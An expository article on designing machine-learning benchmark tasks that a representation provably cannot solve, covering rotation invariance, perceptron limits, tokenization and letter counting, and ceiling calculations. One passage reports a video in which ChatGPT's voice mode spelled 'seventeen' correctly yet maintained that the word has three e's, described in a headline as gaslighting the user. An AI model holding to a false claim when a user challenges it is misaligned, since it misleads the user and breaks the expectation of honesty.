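# Designing Benchmark Tasks That a Given Representation Cannot Solve

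## What it means for a task to be out of reach of a representation

In machine learning, a representation is the encoding through which a system receives its input, such as the pixel values of a photograph or a list of measurements. Most encodings leave something out, so a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) can include questions whose answers depend on a property the encoding omits. Researchers build such tasks to find out why a system fails, to compare designs, and to check claims that a system generalises the way people do.

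Suppose a triangle has corners at (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that it points right, and a program receives only the distances between the corners, which are 2, √10 and √10. A quarter turn that makes the triangle point up moves the corners to (0, 3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but the distances stay the same. The program cannot tell which way the triangle points, even with more training, because all four directions give the same three distances. If right, left, up and down are equally common, the best average score is 25%, the same as guessing.

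The general proof takes one line, and Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015) give it in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*. Write the points as the columns of a matrix X. All the distances follow from the product XᵀX, and rotating or reflecting the figure means multiplying X by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity. Then

(QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX,

so the distances stay as they were. Shifting the whole figure leaves them alone too. The loss has nothing to do with how many numbers the encoding contains: ten points in a plane have 20 coordinates but 45 distances. Dokmanić and colleagues also reconstruct a map of five Swiss cities from a table of train times, which they treat as rough distances. The layout comes out well, but they had to rotate it to line it up with the real map, since a table of travel times holds no information about where north is.

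The same algebra covers mirror images, where the loss matters in practice. Some drug molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions that no rotation turns into each other, and one version of thalidomide is toxic. Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues point out in *Field-based Molecule Generation* (2024) that neural networks given only the distances between atoms cannot tell the two versions apart. About 27% of the molecules in GEOM, a popular collection of drug-like molecules, contain a left-handed or right-handed configuration.

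### Representation, readout and bias

The neuroscientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), defined a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit. He gave the example of numerals, in which thirty-seven is written as 37 in Arabic and 100101 in binary. Arabic numerals make it easy to check whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to check whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. Both systems preserve the number, so anyone can convert one into the other with some effort. The list of distances does not preserve orientation, so no amount of effort can recover it from the list.

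The readout is the part of a learner that turns the representation into an answer. It can be a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the totals, or something as large as a language model. A readout can fail to use information that the representation contains. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models (which take in pictures and text) two photographs of an object on a turntable and asked whether it had turned by a small, medium or large angle. Twelve models averaged 40.5%, while guessing gets 33.3% and people got 88.9%. For three of the models, Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the internal state from which the model produces its own answer. The classifiers scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, so part of the failure was in the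 readout.

Training examples alone never settle what a learner should do with new input. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples, a definition that *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) discusses at length. This is now usually called inductive bias. Suppose a training set holds twenty upright L-shapes, all labelled "blue". The rules "L-shapes are blue" and "upright L-shapes are blue" fit it equally well. How the learner labels an L lying on its side shows which rule its bias favours.

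A quantity f is invariant if it stays the same when the input is transformed, so that f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, give the example of counting the objects on a table, where the count should not depend on the objects' colours, their positions or the lighting. A quantity is equivariant if it changes in a matching way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) illustrates both with an object sliding across a picture. The object's class is invariant to the shift, while its location is equivariant because it moves with the object. For the triangle, the distances are invariant to rotation and the coordinates are equivariant, so the rotation can be worked out from the coordinates before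 and after it.

Higgins and colleagues stress that an invariant map deletes information, because its output is the same for x and g·x. That loss is acceptable in a system built for one task, but it may not be in a general system, since nobody knows in advance which information a later task will need. A benchmark author can deliberately write a task that needs the deleted information.

The task's author has to name the exact transformation that leaves the representation unchanged. *All Paths All at Once* (2026), which presents a method for tracing the routes of chemical reactions, uses several descriptions of a molecule that stay the same when the molecule is rotated. One of them records which atoms bond to which, and it is identical for a molecule and its mirror image. Another uses dihedral angles, which measure the twist along a chain of four atoms and change sign when the molecule is mirrored.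 A task that requires telling left-handed molecules from right-handed ones would be out of reach of the bond record but not of the dihedral angles, although both are "rotation-invariant".

### Two meanings of "rotation-blind"

The word "rotation-blind" covers two defects that have little in common.

In many typefaces a 9 is an upside-down 6, so no readout can reliably tell them apart from features that are invariant to a half turn. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, observe that this invariance suits 0 and 8, which keep their labels when turned, but not 6 and 9. They also prove a lower bound on the error: when several inputs are rotations of one another, an invariant classifier can do no better than give them all their most common label. In *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural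 Representations* (2023), clustering accuracy was low for 6 and 9, and removing every 9 raised overall accuracy for both methods tested. Accuracy on 2 also rose, so the confusion between 6 and 9 probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Features may also preserve orientation without indicating that a rotated shape is the same shape. Tilting a 7 by 60° changes which raw pixels are dark. A reader can still recognise the digit, but nothing in the pixel values marks the two pictures as the same digit. Conventional convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, are not inherently rotation-invariant either, as Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*. Engineers add the invariance with rotated training images or special architectures. The natural test is to train on upright shapes and test on rotated ones. *Robustness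 of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) does this with 5,000 upright training images of each of the ten digits and test images rotated from 15° to 90° in steps of 15°. Stopping at 90° is sensible because a 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9, which makes the right answer unclear.

These defects call for opposite tasks. A task that exposes lost orientation needs an answer that changes when the figure turns, such as whether it is a 6 or a 9, or whether it points up or right. If the defect is a failure to match a turned shape with the upright one, the answer must stay the same as the figure turns. *Deep Learning for 2D and 3D Rotatable Data* (2019), a survey, sorts methods similarly, into those for tasks where rotation must not matter and those for tasks where the rotation is itself an input or an output. Swapping the two tasks would expose neither defect, because the triangle's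 distances are identical at every angle, which makes them ideal for recognising it however it lies, and a system working from pixels can easily learn which way an arrow points.

The phrase "problems requiring rotation invariance" concerns the second defect, the failure to match rotated shapes. The answer to such a problem must stay the same when the input is rotated, which is difficult for features that keep orientation and so differ at every angle. For features that discard orientation, the same problem is about the easiest an author could pick. "Features that do not register rotation" could describe either case, so a benchmark's description should state what happens to the features when the input is rotated. Some failure is certain with any readout if the features discard orientation. If they keep it, a better readout or some rotated training examples may fix the problem, so the limit holds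 only for a stated readout and training set.

Some tasks draw on both abilities. In Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's 1971 mental rotation test, people look at two pictures of a block figure and decide whether the second shows the same figure turned or its mirror image. Mason and colleagues ran a version of it on four families of image encoder (networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers), training a small classifier on the output of each layer. The encoder trained only to name object classes did worse than the others, and middle layers generally did better than final ones. They tentatively suggest that learning class names favours invariance and so discards pose. If that is right, one layer of a network can encode orientation while another loses it, and an author who writes "the representation" has to say which layer. They also argue that a completely rotation-invariant encoding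 would not suit this test, which overstates the case a little. Dihedral angles don't change under rotation but still distinguish mirror images, so an encoding is unsuitable if it is invariant to reflection.

### Why build a task that a system has to fail

People mostly want these tasks for diagnosis, because a low score on a puzzle does not show which step went wrong. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separated perceiving from reasoning on several sets of visual puzzles and sorted the errors by cause. On Bongard-LOGO, one of these sets, 32 of the 38 errors in one set-up came from misreading the pictures and only 6 from faulty reasoning, so the raw score was a poor measure of reasoning. Pairing questions also helps to locate the failure. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found models that read an upside-down image of text well, yet scored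 near zero when they had to work out from the upright image what the text would become after a half turn. Failures are even easier to attribute when the task's author has removed a known property, because one cause is certain from the start.

Such tasks also help in choosing between architectures. Dumitrescu and colleagues built a molecule generator that works with densities in space instead of distances between atoms. On a simplified test, it reproduced the correct mix of left-handed and right-handed molecules, which a generator working only from distances cannot do. However, it gives up rotation invariance, which distance-based designs have automatically, so showing that a design can handle handedness doesn't settle which one a chemist should use.

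*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls for benchmark tasks that evaluate human-like generalisation and broadly applicable inductive biases. The ARC Prize, which runs a well-known puzzle competition, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that artificial general intelligence has not arrived as long as anyone can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. A task beyond the reach of a representation can produce such a gap merely because people and the program receive different inputs. For example, a program given only a triangle's side lengths, 2, √10 and √10, cannot tell which way the triangle points, and neither can a person given only those numbers. A person who succeeds by looking at the triangle has more information than the program, so the gap is no evidence about how either of them reasons. A comparison bears on inductive bias only if both have access to the information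 and differ in what they do with it.

### Adversarial examples and hard puzzles

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The original and altered pictures can look identical to a person, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes the same point in its definition. A 6 and a 9, by contrast, look obviously different to a person but have the same features. An attacker typically starts from one trained model and searches for inputs that fool it, although Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same inputs often fool other models too. A benchmark author can start from the encoding before anyone has trained a model, and if the encoding has discarded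 the information the task needs, no readout can recover it.

A closer parallel comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018). *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* showed that deep networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too invariant to relevant ones. The researchers could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard collections without changing the network's hidden activations. The original and altered images are in effect a collision pair, two inputs with the same representation and different correct answers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) calls such inputs "invariance-based" adversarial examples, and reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones. This invariance is a product of training, and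 another training run might remove it, whereas the triangle's invariance follows from the definition of distance.

Tasks can also be merely hard. The best-known examples are the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) traces to a 2019 paper by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* explains one puzzle in which L-shaped objects become blue, U-shaped ones pink and h-shaped ones red, whatever their size, position or rotation.

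ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be accessible to people and difficult for AI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the benchmark's yearly competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A plain list of cell colours contains the whole puzzle, so better systems were enough to close most of the gap. But no system can recover the triangle's direction from its three distances unless it is also given the coordinates.

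## Choosing what kind of limit the task will rest on

A representation can make a learner fail for four reasons, and each supports a different claim. A two-by-two grid of pixels, labelled a, b, c and d clockwise from the top left, is enough to show all four. Exactly two pixels are lit, which gives six possible patterns. The learner must answer "adjacent" when the lit pixels share a side (ab, bc, cd and da) and "diagonal" when they are at opposite corners (ac and bd).

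| Limit | On the grid | What removes it | What an author can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | The learner receives only the number of lit pixels, which is always 2 | Another representation | No readout can solve the task through this representation |
| Missing symmetry | The learner receives the pixels, but trains only on ab and ac | Training on the other patterns, or building in invariance to quarter turns | This learner, with this training set, does not generalise to turned patterns |
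| Weak readout | The learner receives the pixels and trains on all six patterns, but can only add up weighted pixels | A stronger readout | No readout of this kind can solve the task |
| Unlearned code | Each pattern arrives as an arbitrary number, such as 17 for ab, and the key is in other data | Learning the key | This system has not learned the key, or does not use it |

A task that rests on lost information supports the broadest claim, because the limit holds for any readout. If all six patterns are equally common, a program that receives only the number 2 can do no better than answer "adjacent" every time, which is right for four of the six. But no inductive bias could help, so a failure isn't evidence about the learner's bias.

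An author who wants to study bias should rest the task on a missing symmetry. Several rules fit the training examples ab ("adjacent") and ac ("diagonal"). Under one, a pattern is adjacent if b is lit. Under another, the answer depends on the pattern's shape, regardless of rotation. On the other four patterns, the rule about b gets only bc right, while the rule about shape gets all four, so the score helps to show which rule the learner picked up. A weak readout or an unlearned code can produce an equally low score, though, so an author who overlooks them may misidentify the cause.

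### A weak readout, worked in full

Suppose a linear classifier gives the pixels a, b, c and d the weights p, q, r and s, with sum W. A pattern's score is the total weight of its lit pixels, so the adjacent patterns score

p + q, q + r, r + s, s + p.

Each weight appears twice, so these four scores add up to 2W and their mean is W/2. The diagonal patterns score p + r and q + s, which add up to W, so their mean is also W/2. If a threshold separated the classes, every score in one class would be higher than every score in the other, and the means would differ. The means are equal for any weights, so no linear classifier gets all six patterns right.

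Rotating the grid gives the same result. Over four quarter turns, any pattern with two lit pixels lights each position twice, so its average score is W/2 whether those pixels are adjacent or diagonal.

A linear classifier can still do better than guessing when the means are equal. Suppose the weights are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the classifier answers "adjacent" when the total is above 0.5. All four adjacent patterns score 1 and ac scores 0, so it classifies these five correctly and gets only bd wrong, because bd scores 2. Its accuracy is 83%, even though a linear classifier provably cannot get all six patterns right.

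This ceiling depends on how often each pattern appears in the test. Every linear classifier misclassifies at least one of the two diagonal patterns or at least two of the four adjacent ones. If the test shows both classes equally often, either mistake lowers the score by at least 25 points, so the best possible score is 75%. Readers told only that the task is "not linearly separable" may expect a score near chance, so it is better to state the ceiling as well.

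Adding the single feature ac + bd, where a lit pixel is 1 and a dark one is 0, solves the task. The feature is 1 for both diagonal patterns and 0 for the other four, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The pixels already contained all the information needed, but a linear classifier cannot multiply two of them together. With two pixels lit, a pattern is adjacent exactly when one of a and c is lit and the other is dark. The task is therefore a form of "exclusive or" (XOR), the textbook example of a function that a linear classifier cannot compute.

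### Minsky and Papert's theorems

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert developed this kind of argument into a general theory in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their perceptron computes simple features of an image, takes their weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. They graded tasks by "order", the smallest k for which some perceptron can solve the task using features that each depend on at most k pixels. The grid task has order 2 because products of two pixels are enough to solve it but single pixels are not.

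Minsky and Papert's group invariance theorem covers tasks whose answer stays the same under a group of transformations, such as quarter turns. Suppose a perceptron solves such a task, and turning any of its features gives a feature that is also in its set. Then some perceptron solves the task with equal weights on all features that turn into one another. The proof averages the original perceptron's scores over an image and its turned copies. These images all have the same right answer, so their scores fall on the same side of the threshold, and so does the average. Averaging the scores is equivalent to averaging the weights over the features that turn into one another, which makes those weights equal.

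The grid's symmetries can move any of the four pixels to the position of any other, so if any linear classifier worked, one with four equal weights would work too. But an equal-weight classifier gives all six patterns the same score, so no linear classifier works.

The theorem is most useful when there are too many possible weights to check by hand, as with parity (whether the number of lit pixels is odd). Any feature that depends on at most k pixels can be written as a weighted sum of products of at most k pixels. Rearranging the pixels does not change parity, so by the theorem all products of the same size can have the same weight. The score then depends only on m, the number of lit pixels. Among m lit pixels there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and in general the number of groups of size j is a polynomial in m of degree j. The score of a perceptron of order k is therefore a polynomial in m of degree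 at most k, which can cross the threshold at most k times. On an image with n pixels, the score has to cross the threshold n times, once at each step from m = 0 to m = n, so k must be at least n. For an image of 20 by 20 pixels, at least one feature has to depend on all 400.

Minsky and Papert also showed that no fixed order is enough to decide whether a figure is connected (all in one piece) once images can be arbitrarily large. They proved that, among properties that survive stretching and bending, a perceptron of fixed order can compute only those determined by the number of pieces minus the number of holes. A solid disc has one piece and no holes, and a disc beside a separate ring has two pieces and one hole, so the difference is 1 for both. Only the first is connected, so a perceptron of fixed order cannot decide connectedness. People struggle to judge by eye whether the design on the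 book's cover is connected, so a task that a perceptron cannot solve can also be hard for people.

Multilayer networks have hidden units between the input and the output, and two such units solve the grid task. One switches on when a + c exceeds 1.5, the other when b + d exceeds 1.5, and the network outputs "diagonal" if either is on. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of simple units can compute any logical function, but they lacked a good way to train the hidden units. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised backpropagation, which adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the error, and said that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning had been misplaced.

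Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold for perceptrons as they defined them, but H. D. Block, an early reviewer, objected that the definition was too narrow. A benchmark author who proves a limit on linear readouts and calls it a limit of neural networks would deserve a similar objection.

### What a missing symmetry costs in training examples

A network that can represent the solution may still need a great many examples to find it. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, analyse what is effectively a larger version of the grid task. In a ring of d pixels, two are lit. They are either neighbours or have one pixel between them, and the two classes are equally common. When d = 4, this is the grid task, because two corners with one between them are diagonally opposite.

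In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, and the design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours. Suppose pixels 500, 501 and 502 are dark in every training example. Swapping 501 with 502 leaves the training set unchanged but turns the test pattern "500 and 501" (neighbours) into "500 and 502" (not neighbours). Standard training from random starting weights treats all pixels alike, so the network is as likely to answer "neighbours" for one pattern as for the other, and its average accuracy over the two is 50%.

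Li and colleagues prove that a learner with this property needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, needs at most log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples to make no errors with probability 1 − δ, provided that training finds a network that fits the examples. For a ring of 1,000 pixels, the fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to reach an expected error of a quarter, while the convolutional one needs at most nine for a 99% chance of making no errors, which is about as many as it takes to be confident of having seen both classes.

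Their main result has a wider gap. The task is to decide whether, in a list of 2d random numbers, the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the rest. A fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples, while the number a convolutional network needs does not grow with d. The fully connected network needs that many because its training procedure works equally well on every rotated version of the data. To learn one task, it effectively has to be able to learn all the rotated versions, and a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable angles.

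They also trained networks to classify colour images by whether the red or the green channel was stronger. Small convolutional networks, with ten channels in each hidden layer, consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units, both on random noise and on photographs. A wide enough fully connected network can match any convolutional one, so the difference came from the combination of architecture and training rather than from what the networks could compute.

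Ng (2004) proved an earlier result of this kind in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Suppose the input has n features and the label depends only on whether the first exceeds some threshold. A method that is good at picking out relevant features needs a number of examples proportional to log n. But for any rotationally invariant learner, some task of this sort takes on the order of n/ε examples to reach an error of ε. Ng also compared two versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 100 training examples with one relevant feature. The error stayed very low, even with 1,000 features, for the version that penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The other version penalises the squares of the weights, which makes it rotationally invariant, and its error climbed towards 50%.

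In Ng's theorem, "rotation" means rotating the space of features, for example by replacing height and weight with two blends of them, rather than turning an image. A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test data together leaves its predictions the same. Such a learner would do as well on digits that are all upside down as on digits that are all upright. This doesn't help it when the training digits are upright and the test digits are upside down, which is the case a benchmark on turned shapes examines. Ng's theorem measures how much a symmetry hurts a learner when the task does not share it. The fully connected network on the ring is hurt in a similar way, because it treats all orderings of the pixels alike, although the task depends on their order. The convolutional network does share the task's symmetry, since moving both lit pixels one place along the ring never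 changes the answer.

Results like these support a claim about how many examples a learner needs, not a claim that it can never succeed. The clearest way to report such a limit is to plot accuracy against the number and variety of training examples. The proofs assume that training starts from random weights that favour no pixel over another. A network already trained on millions of photographs does not meet that condition, so its limits have to be measured.

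### Letters inside tokens

An unlearned code presents information in a form that the learner can read only after learning the key from other data. The best-known example is counting the letters in a word. Most language models do not receive letters, because a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into chunks from a fixed list and replaces each chunk, or token, with its number on that list. The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4 cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*).

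Tokenization preserves a word's spelling. Each token has one fixed spelling, so anyone with the token list can recover every letter. Two words with different numbers of r's therefore never produce the same tokens, and the highest possible accuracy at counting them is 100%. But a model has to learn the spellings from its training text, and it has to learn many versions of the same word, because capitals, spaces and punctuation change how the word is split into tokens. Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens across the variants of "strawberry" that they list, and 11 versions of "apple" in GPT-4's token list.

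Models learn much of how their tokens are spelled. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about seven billion parameters to spell out single tokens. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% completely correctly and Amber only 58.86%, so the amount learned depends heavily on the model. They then trained small classifiers to read letters from the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. For three of the four models, the classifiers identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did worse on later letters. Nearly all the letters were readable in the upper layers, so the network seems to rebuild the spelling as it processes the token.

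Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, give the embedding a larger role. In all 16 open models they tested, linear classifiers could read something about a word's first, last and most frequent letters from its tokens, even when the sentence contained no question about spelling. About 70% of this signal was already in the embedding. Hiraoka and Inui found that linear classifiers could not read letters from embeddings at all, but they used single tokens and tested for letters by position, so the two results are not directly comparable. Acharya and colleagues also tested the point where the model is about to answer a question about the word. In small models, the classifiers could read less about the letters there than from the word's own tokens, while in large models they could read more. A model can therefore have learned a word's spelling and still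 fail to use it to answer the question.

Scores on letter counting vary widely. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on words and strings of four to ten letters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o managed 89%. They correctly gave the position of a letter's first occurrence only 44% of the time, and of its last occurrence 32%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that smaller open models, versions of LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on letter counting. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, typically "1", whatever the word.

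Newer open models do better on a related task. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models for the total number of characters in a string, and accuracy within the Qwen3.5 family rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 96% at 27 billion. On a harder task, returning the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best of the eight models got 6.75% right. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so we can infer little from these scores about the leading closed models. According to Rabe and colleagues, many models now answer the original "strawberry" question correctly, but recent ones still got small variants of it wrong. The original question is so well known that a right answer to it is weak evidence of a general ability.

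It is less clear how much of the remaining error comes from the tokens. Larni and colleagues found that, without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, though, and Uzan and Pinter found that counting errors were much more strongly associated with the word's length and the true count than with the number of tokens. Larni and colleagues made a more convincing comparison by matching English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenisers cut into smaller pieces. Most comparisons across their tasks showed no significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. Uzan and Pinter's results also suggest that tokens affect accuracy in finding a letter's position, since accuracy fell as the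 token containing the letter got longer.

Rabe and colleagues trained two small models that were identical except that one had the spelling of each token built into its embedding. Adding the spelling raised counting accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%, but most answers were still wrong, and neither model could spell a single word backwards. Missing spelling information was therefore only part of the problem in these models.

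Models can also fail after spelling a word correctly. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and then maintained that the word has three e's. An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was running an older model, not GPT-6. A single video is weak evidence about any model, but this failure cannot have happened because the model hadn't learned the spelling.

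Models also have a limit on how many items they can count. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items, separated by commas or other marks, and asked how many there were. Among models whose limit they could determine, the median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 kept count up to 317. Step-by-step reasoning did not raise the median, although it multiplied the amount of text that models produced. "Strawberry" has only ten letters, so this limit is unlikely to explain a wrong answer about it. But if an author makes a letter-counting task harder by using very long strings, the task might measure the length at which models lose count instead of whether they know the spelling.

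Wrong letter counts therefore show only that a particular model, under particular conditions, did not recover or use the spelling, or did not count correctly. Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell the word first, or letting it run code, can reduce the errors without any change to the tokeniser. To attribute the errors to the tokenisation, an author has to show that the same model counts correctly when each letter is a separate token.

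## Proving the limit and computing the best possible score

If a task rests on lost information, its author can prove the limit before running any system, and one collision pair is enough. Write r(x) for the representation of an input x and h for the readout, so that the system's answer is h(r(x)). Suppose two inputs x and x′ have different correct answers but the same representation. Then

r(x) = r(x′), so h(r(x)) = h(r(x′)).

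The system gives both inputs the same answer, so at least one of those answers is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on how h works or was trained, so it applies to both a linear classifier and the largest language model.

Answering at random doesn't help on average. A random readout has the same chance of giving any particular answer to x as to x′. If it answers x correctly with probability p, it answers x′ correctly with probability at most 1 − p, so on average it gets at most one of the two right.

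### From one pair to a whole test

The best possible readout gives, for each representation, whichever answer is most often correct for inputs with that representation. Its accuracy is the ceiling:

ceiling = E[ max over y of P(y | r(x)) ].

In words, this is the expected probability of the most likely answer y given the representation. Suppose the triangle from the first section points up in 40% of the items and in each of the other three directions in 20%. All the items have the same three distances, so the best readout always outputs "up" and scores 40%.

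Statisticians call the lowest possible error rate, 1 minus the ceiling, the Bayes error. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, point out that transforming the input can raise the Bayes error but never lower it. The Bayes error stays the same if the transformation gives different inputs different codes. A benchmark author can therefore prove a ceiling for any one stage of a system, such as the output of an image encoder, and that ceiling holds for everything the system computes from that output.

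Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, calculated a ceiling of this kind and then measured a network against it. The network received two pictures of three coloured ducks and had to identify the rotation between them, which was always a multiple of 45°. In one version of the task, the researchers reversed the sign of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. The network could not use left and right because its design kept its answer the same when both pictures were rotated together. Reversing the sign does not change two of the eight possible answers, 0° and 180°, so the network could get all of these right. For the other six, it could do no better than choose between two equally likely answers. The ceiling was therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and the measured accuracy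 matched it.

The formula is simpler for a test built from collision pairs. If c is the share of items that lie in such pairs, a blind system gets at most half of those items right, so

ceiling = 1 − c/2.

In a test of 1,000 items with 400 in collision pairs, the system can correctly answer at most the other 600 and 200 of the 400, for a score of 80%. The best possible score is lower if several pairs with different answers share one representation, or if some of the other items also collide.

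In their later work on correct and incorrect symmetry, Wang and colleagues tested the same formula on a simulated robot whose control network could not tell left from right. The robot had to either stack two objects, where left and right don't matter, or sort them by pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. If a fraction c of the tasks are sorting tasks, the highest possible success rate is again 1 − c/2. The robot's success rate closely followed this limit as the researchers varied c.

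Wang and colleagues' experiment with printed digits shows that a calculated ceiling can be too low when collisions are not exact. They calculated a ceiling of 90% for a network whose answer stays the same under quarter turns and mirroring, assuming it could get only half of the 6s and half of the 9s right. The network scored 92.5%, with 63% on the 6s and 76% on the 9s. They suggest that a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. The theorem still holds, but 90% was not a true ceiling because those digits were not exact collision pairs.

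### Scoring pairs instead of items

On a test made only of collision pairs, a blind system can score 50% by always giving the same answer. A system that solves some pairs and guesses on the rest might score only a little more. The pair score separates the two systems better because it counts a pair only when both answers are right.

When questions have two possible answers and each pair contains one item with each answer, a deterministic blind system gets exactly one item of each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is 0. A blind system that guesses independently on each item, giving one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, gets both right with probability p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the expected pair score is at most 25%.

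Suppose a system believed to be blind gets 40 of 100 pairs right. Guessing would give at most 25 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The result is about 3.5 standard deviations above the bound, and a guessing system would do this well only about seven times in 10,000. Either the system received information that the proof rules out, or its guesses were not independent. If the system is deterministic, even one correct pair is enough to draw this conclusion.

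A system's answers to the two items of a pair are not independent if it has access to its earlier answers. A blind system that receives both items in one conversation can give them opposite answers, which raises its expected pair score to 50%. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tests models on pairs of images that look clearly different but get similar codes from an image encoder. It avoids this problem by giving the model each question separately.

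A further check is to count the reversed pairs, those in which both answers are wrong. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses this check on a test in which a language model has to flag code with a security flaw and clear the repaired version. A system that flags each version with probability p, flawed or repaired, gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a "net score" whose expected value is zero for every p. The net score is also zero on average for the system that remembers its first answer and gives the opposite one, since that system gets half of the pairs right and reverses the other half.

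A low pair score, however, does not prove that a system is blind. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave the models the full text of both versions, including the repair, so their pairs are not collision pairs. Yet 65 of the 68 models scored below 25%, mostly because they gave both versions the same answer. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs in the main test set and got only 11% of the pairs right. On the same answers, its F1 score (a common measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms) was 0.67, the best of the seven models that the researchers ran through an API. A program that flags everything would also score 0.67.

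### Four points on a circle

The distances between a triangle's corners leave out which way it points but fix its shape. With four points, an unordered list of distances can fail to fix even the shape. Two sets of points on a circle show this:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0°, 45°, 90°, 225° | 0°, 45°, 135°, 180° |
| Angles from the first point to the others | 45°, 90°, 135° | 45°, 135°, 180° |
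| Angles from the second point to the third and fourth | 45°, 180° | 90°, 135° |
| Angle from the third point to the fourth | 135° | 45° |
| Gaps between neighbours, going round | 45°, 45°, 135°, 135° | 45°, 90°, 45°, 180° |

The six sorted angles in both sets are 45°, 45°, 90°, 135°, 135° and 180°. The straight-line distance between two points on a circle depends only on the angle between them, so the sorted distances are also the same.

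The sets have different shapes. Rotating a set only changes where its list of gaps starts, and reflecting it reverses the list. The two 45° gaps are next to each other in set A but not in set B, so no rotation or reflection turns one set into the other.

To make this a collision pair, an author only needs a question with different answers for the two sets, such as "Is any point 45° away from two others?" The answer is yes for set A, because of the point at 45°, and no for set B. Anyone with a drawing can see this. If both sets are equally common, a system that receives only the sorted angles can't score above 50%, even if the author rotates the sets to produce thousands of items.

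Boutin and Kemper (2004) had already published this example in *On reconstructing n-point configurations from the distribution of distances or areas*. They also examined lists of triangle areas, which determine every set of four points in the plane up to area-preserving transformations. Two sets of five points, however, can have the same list even when no such transformation relates them.

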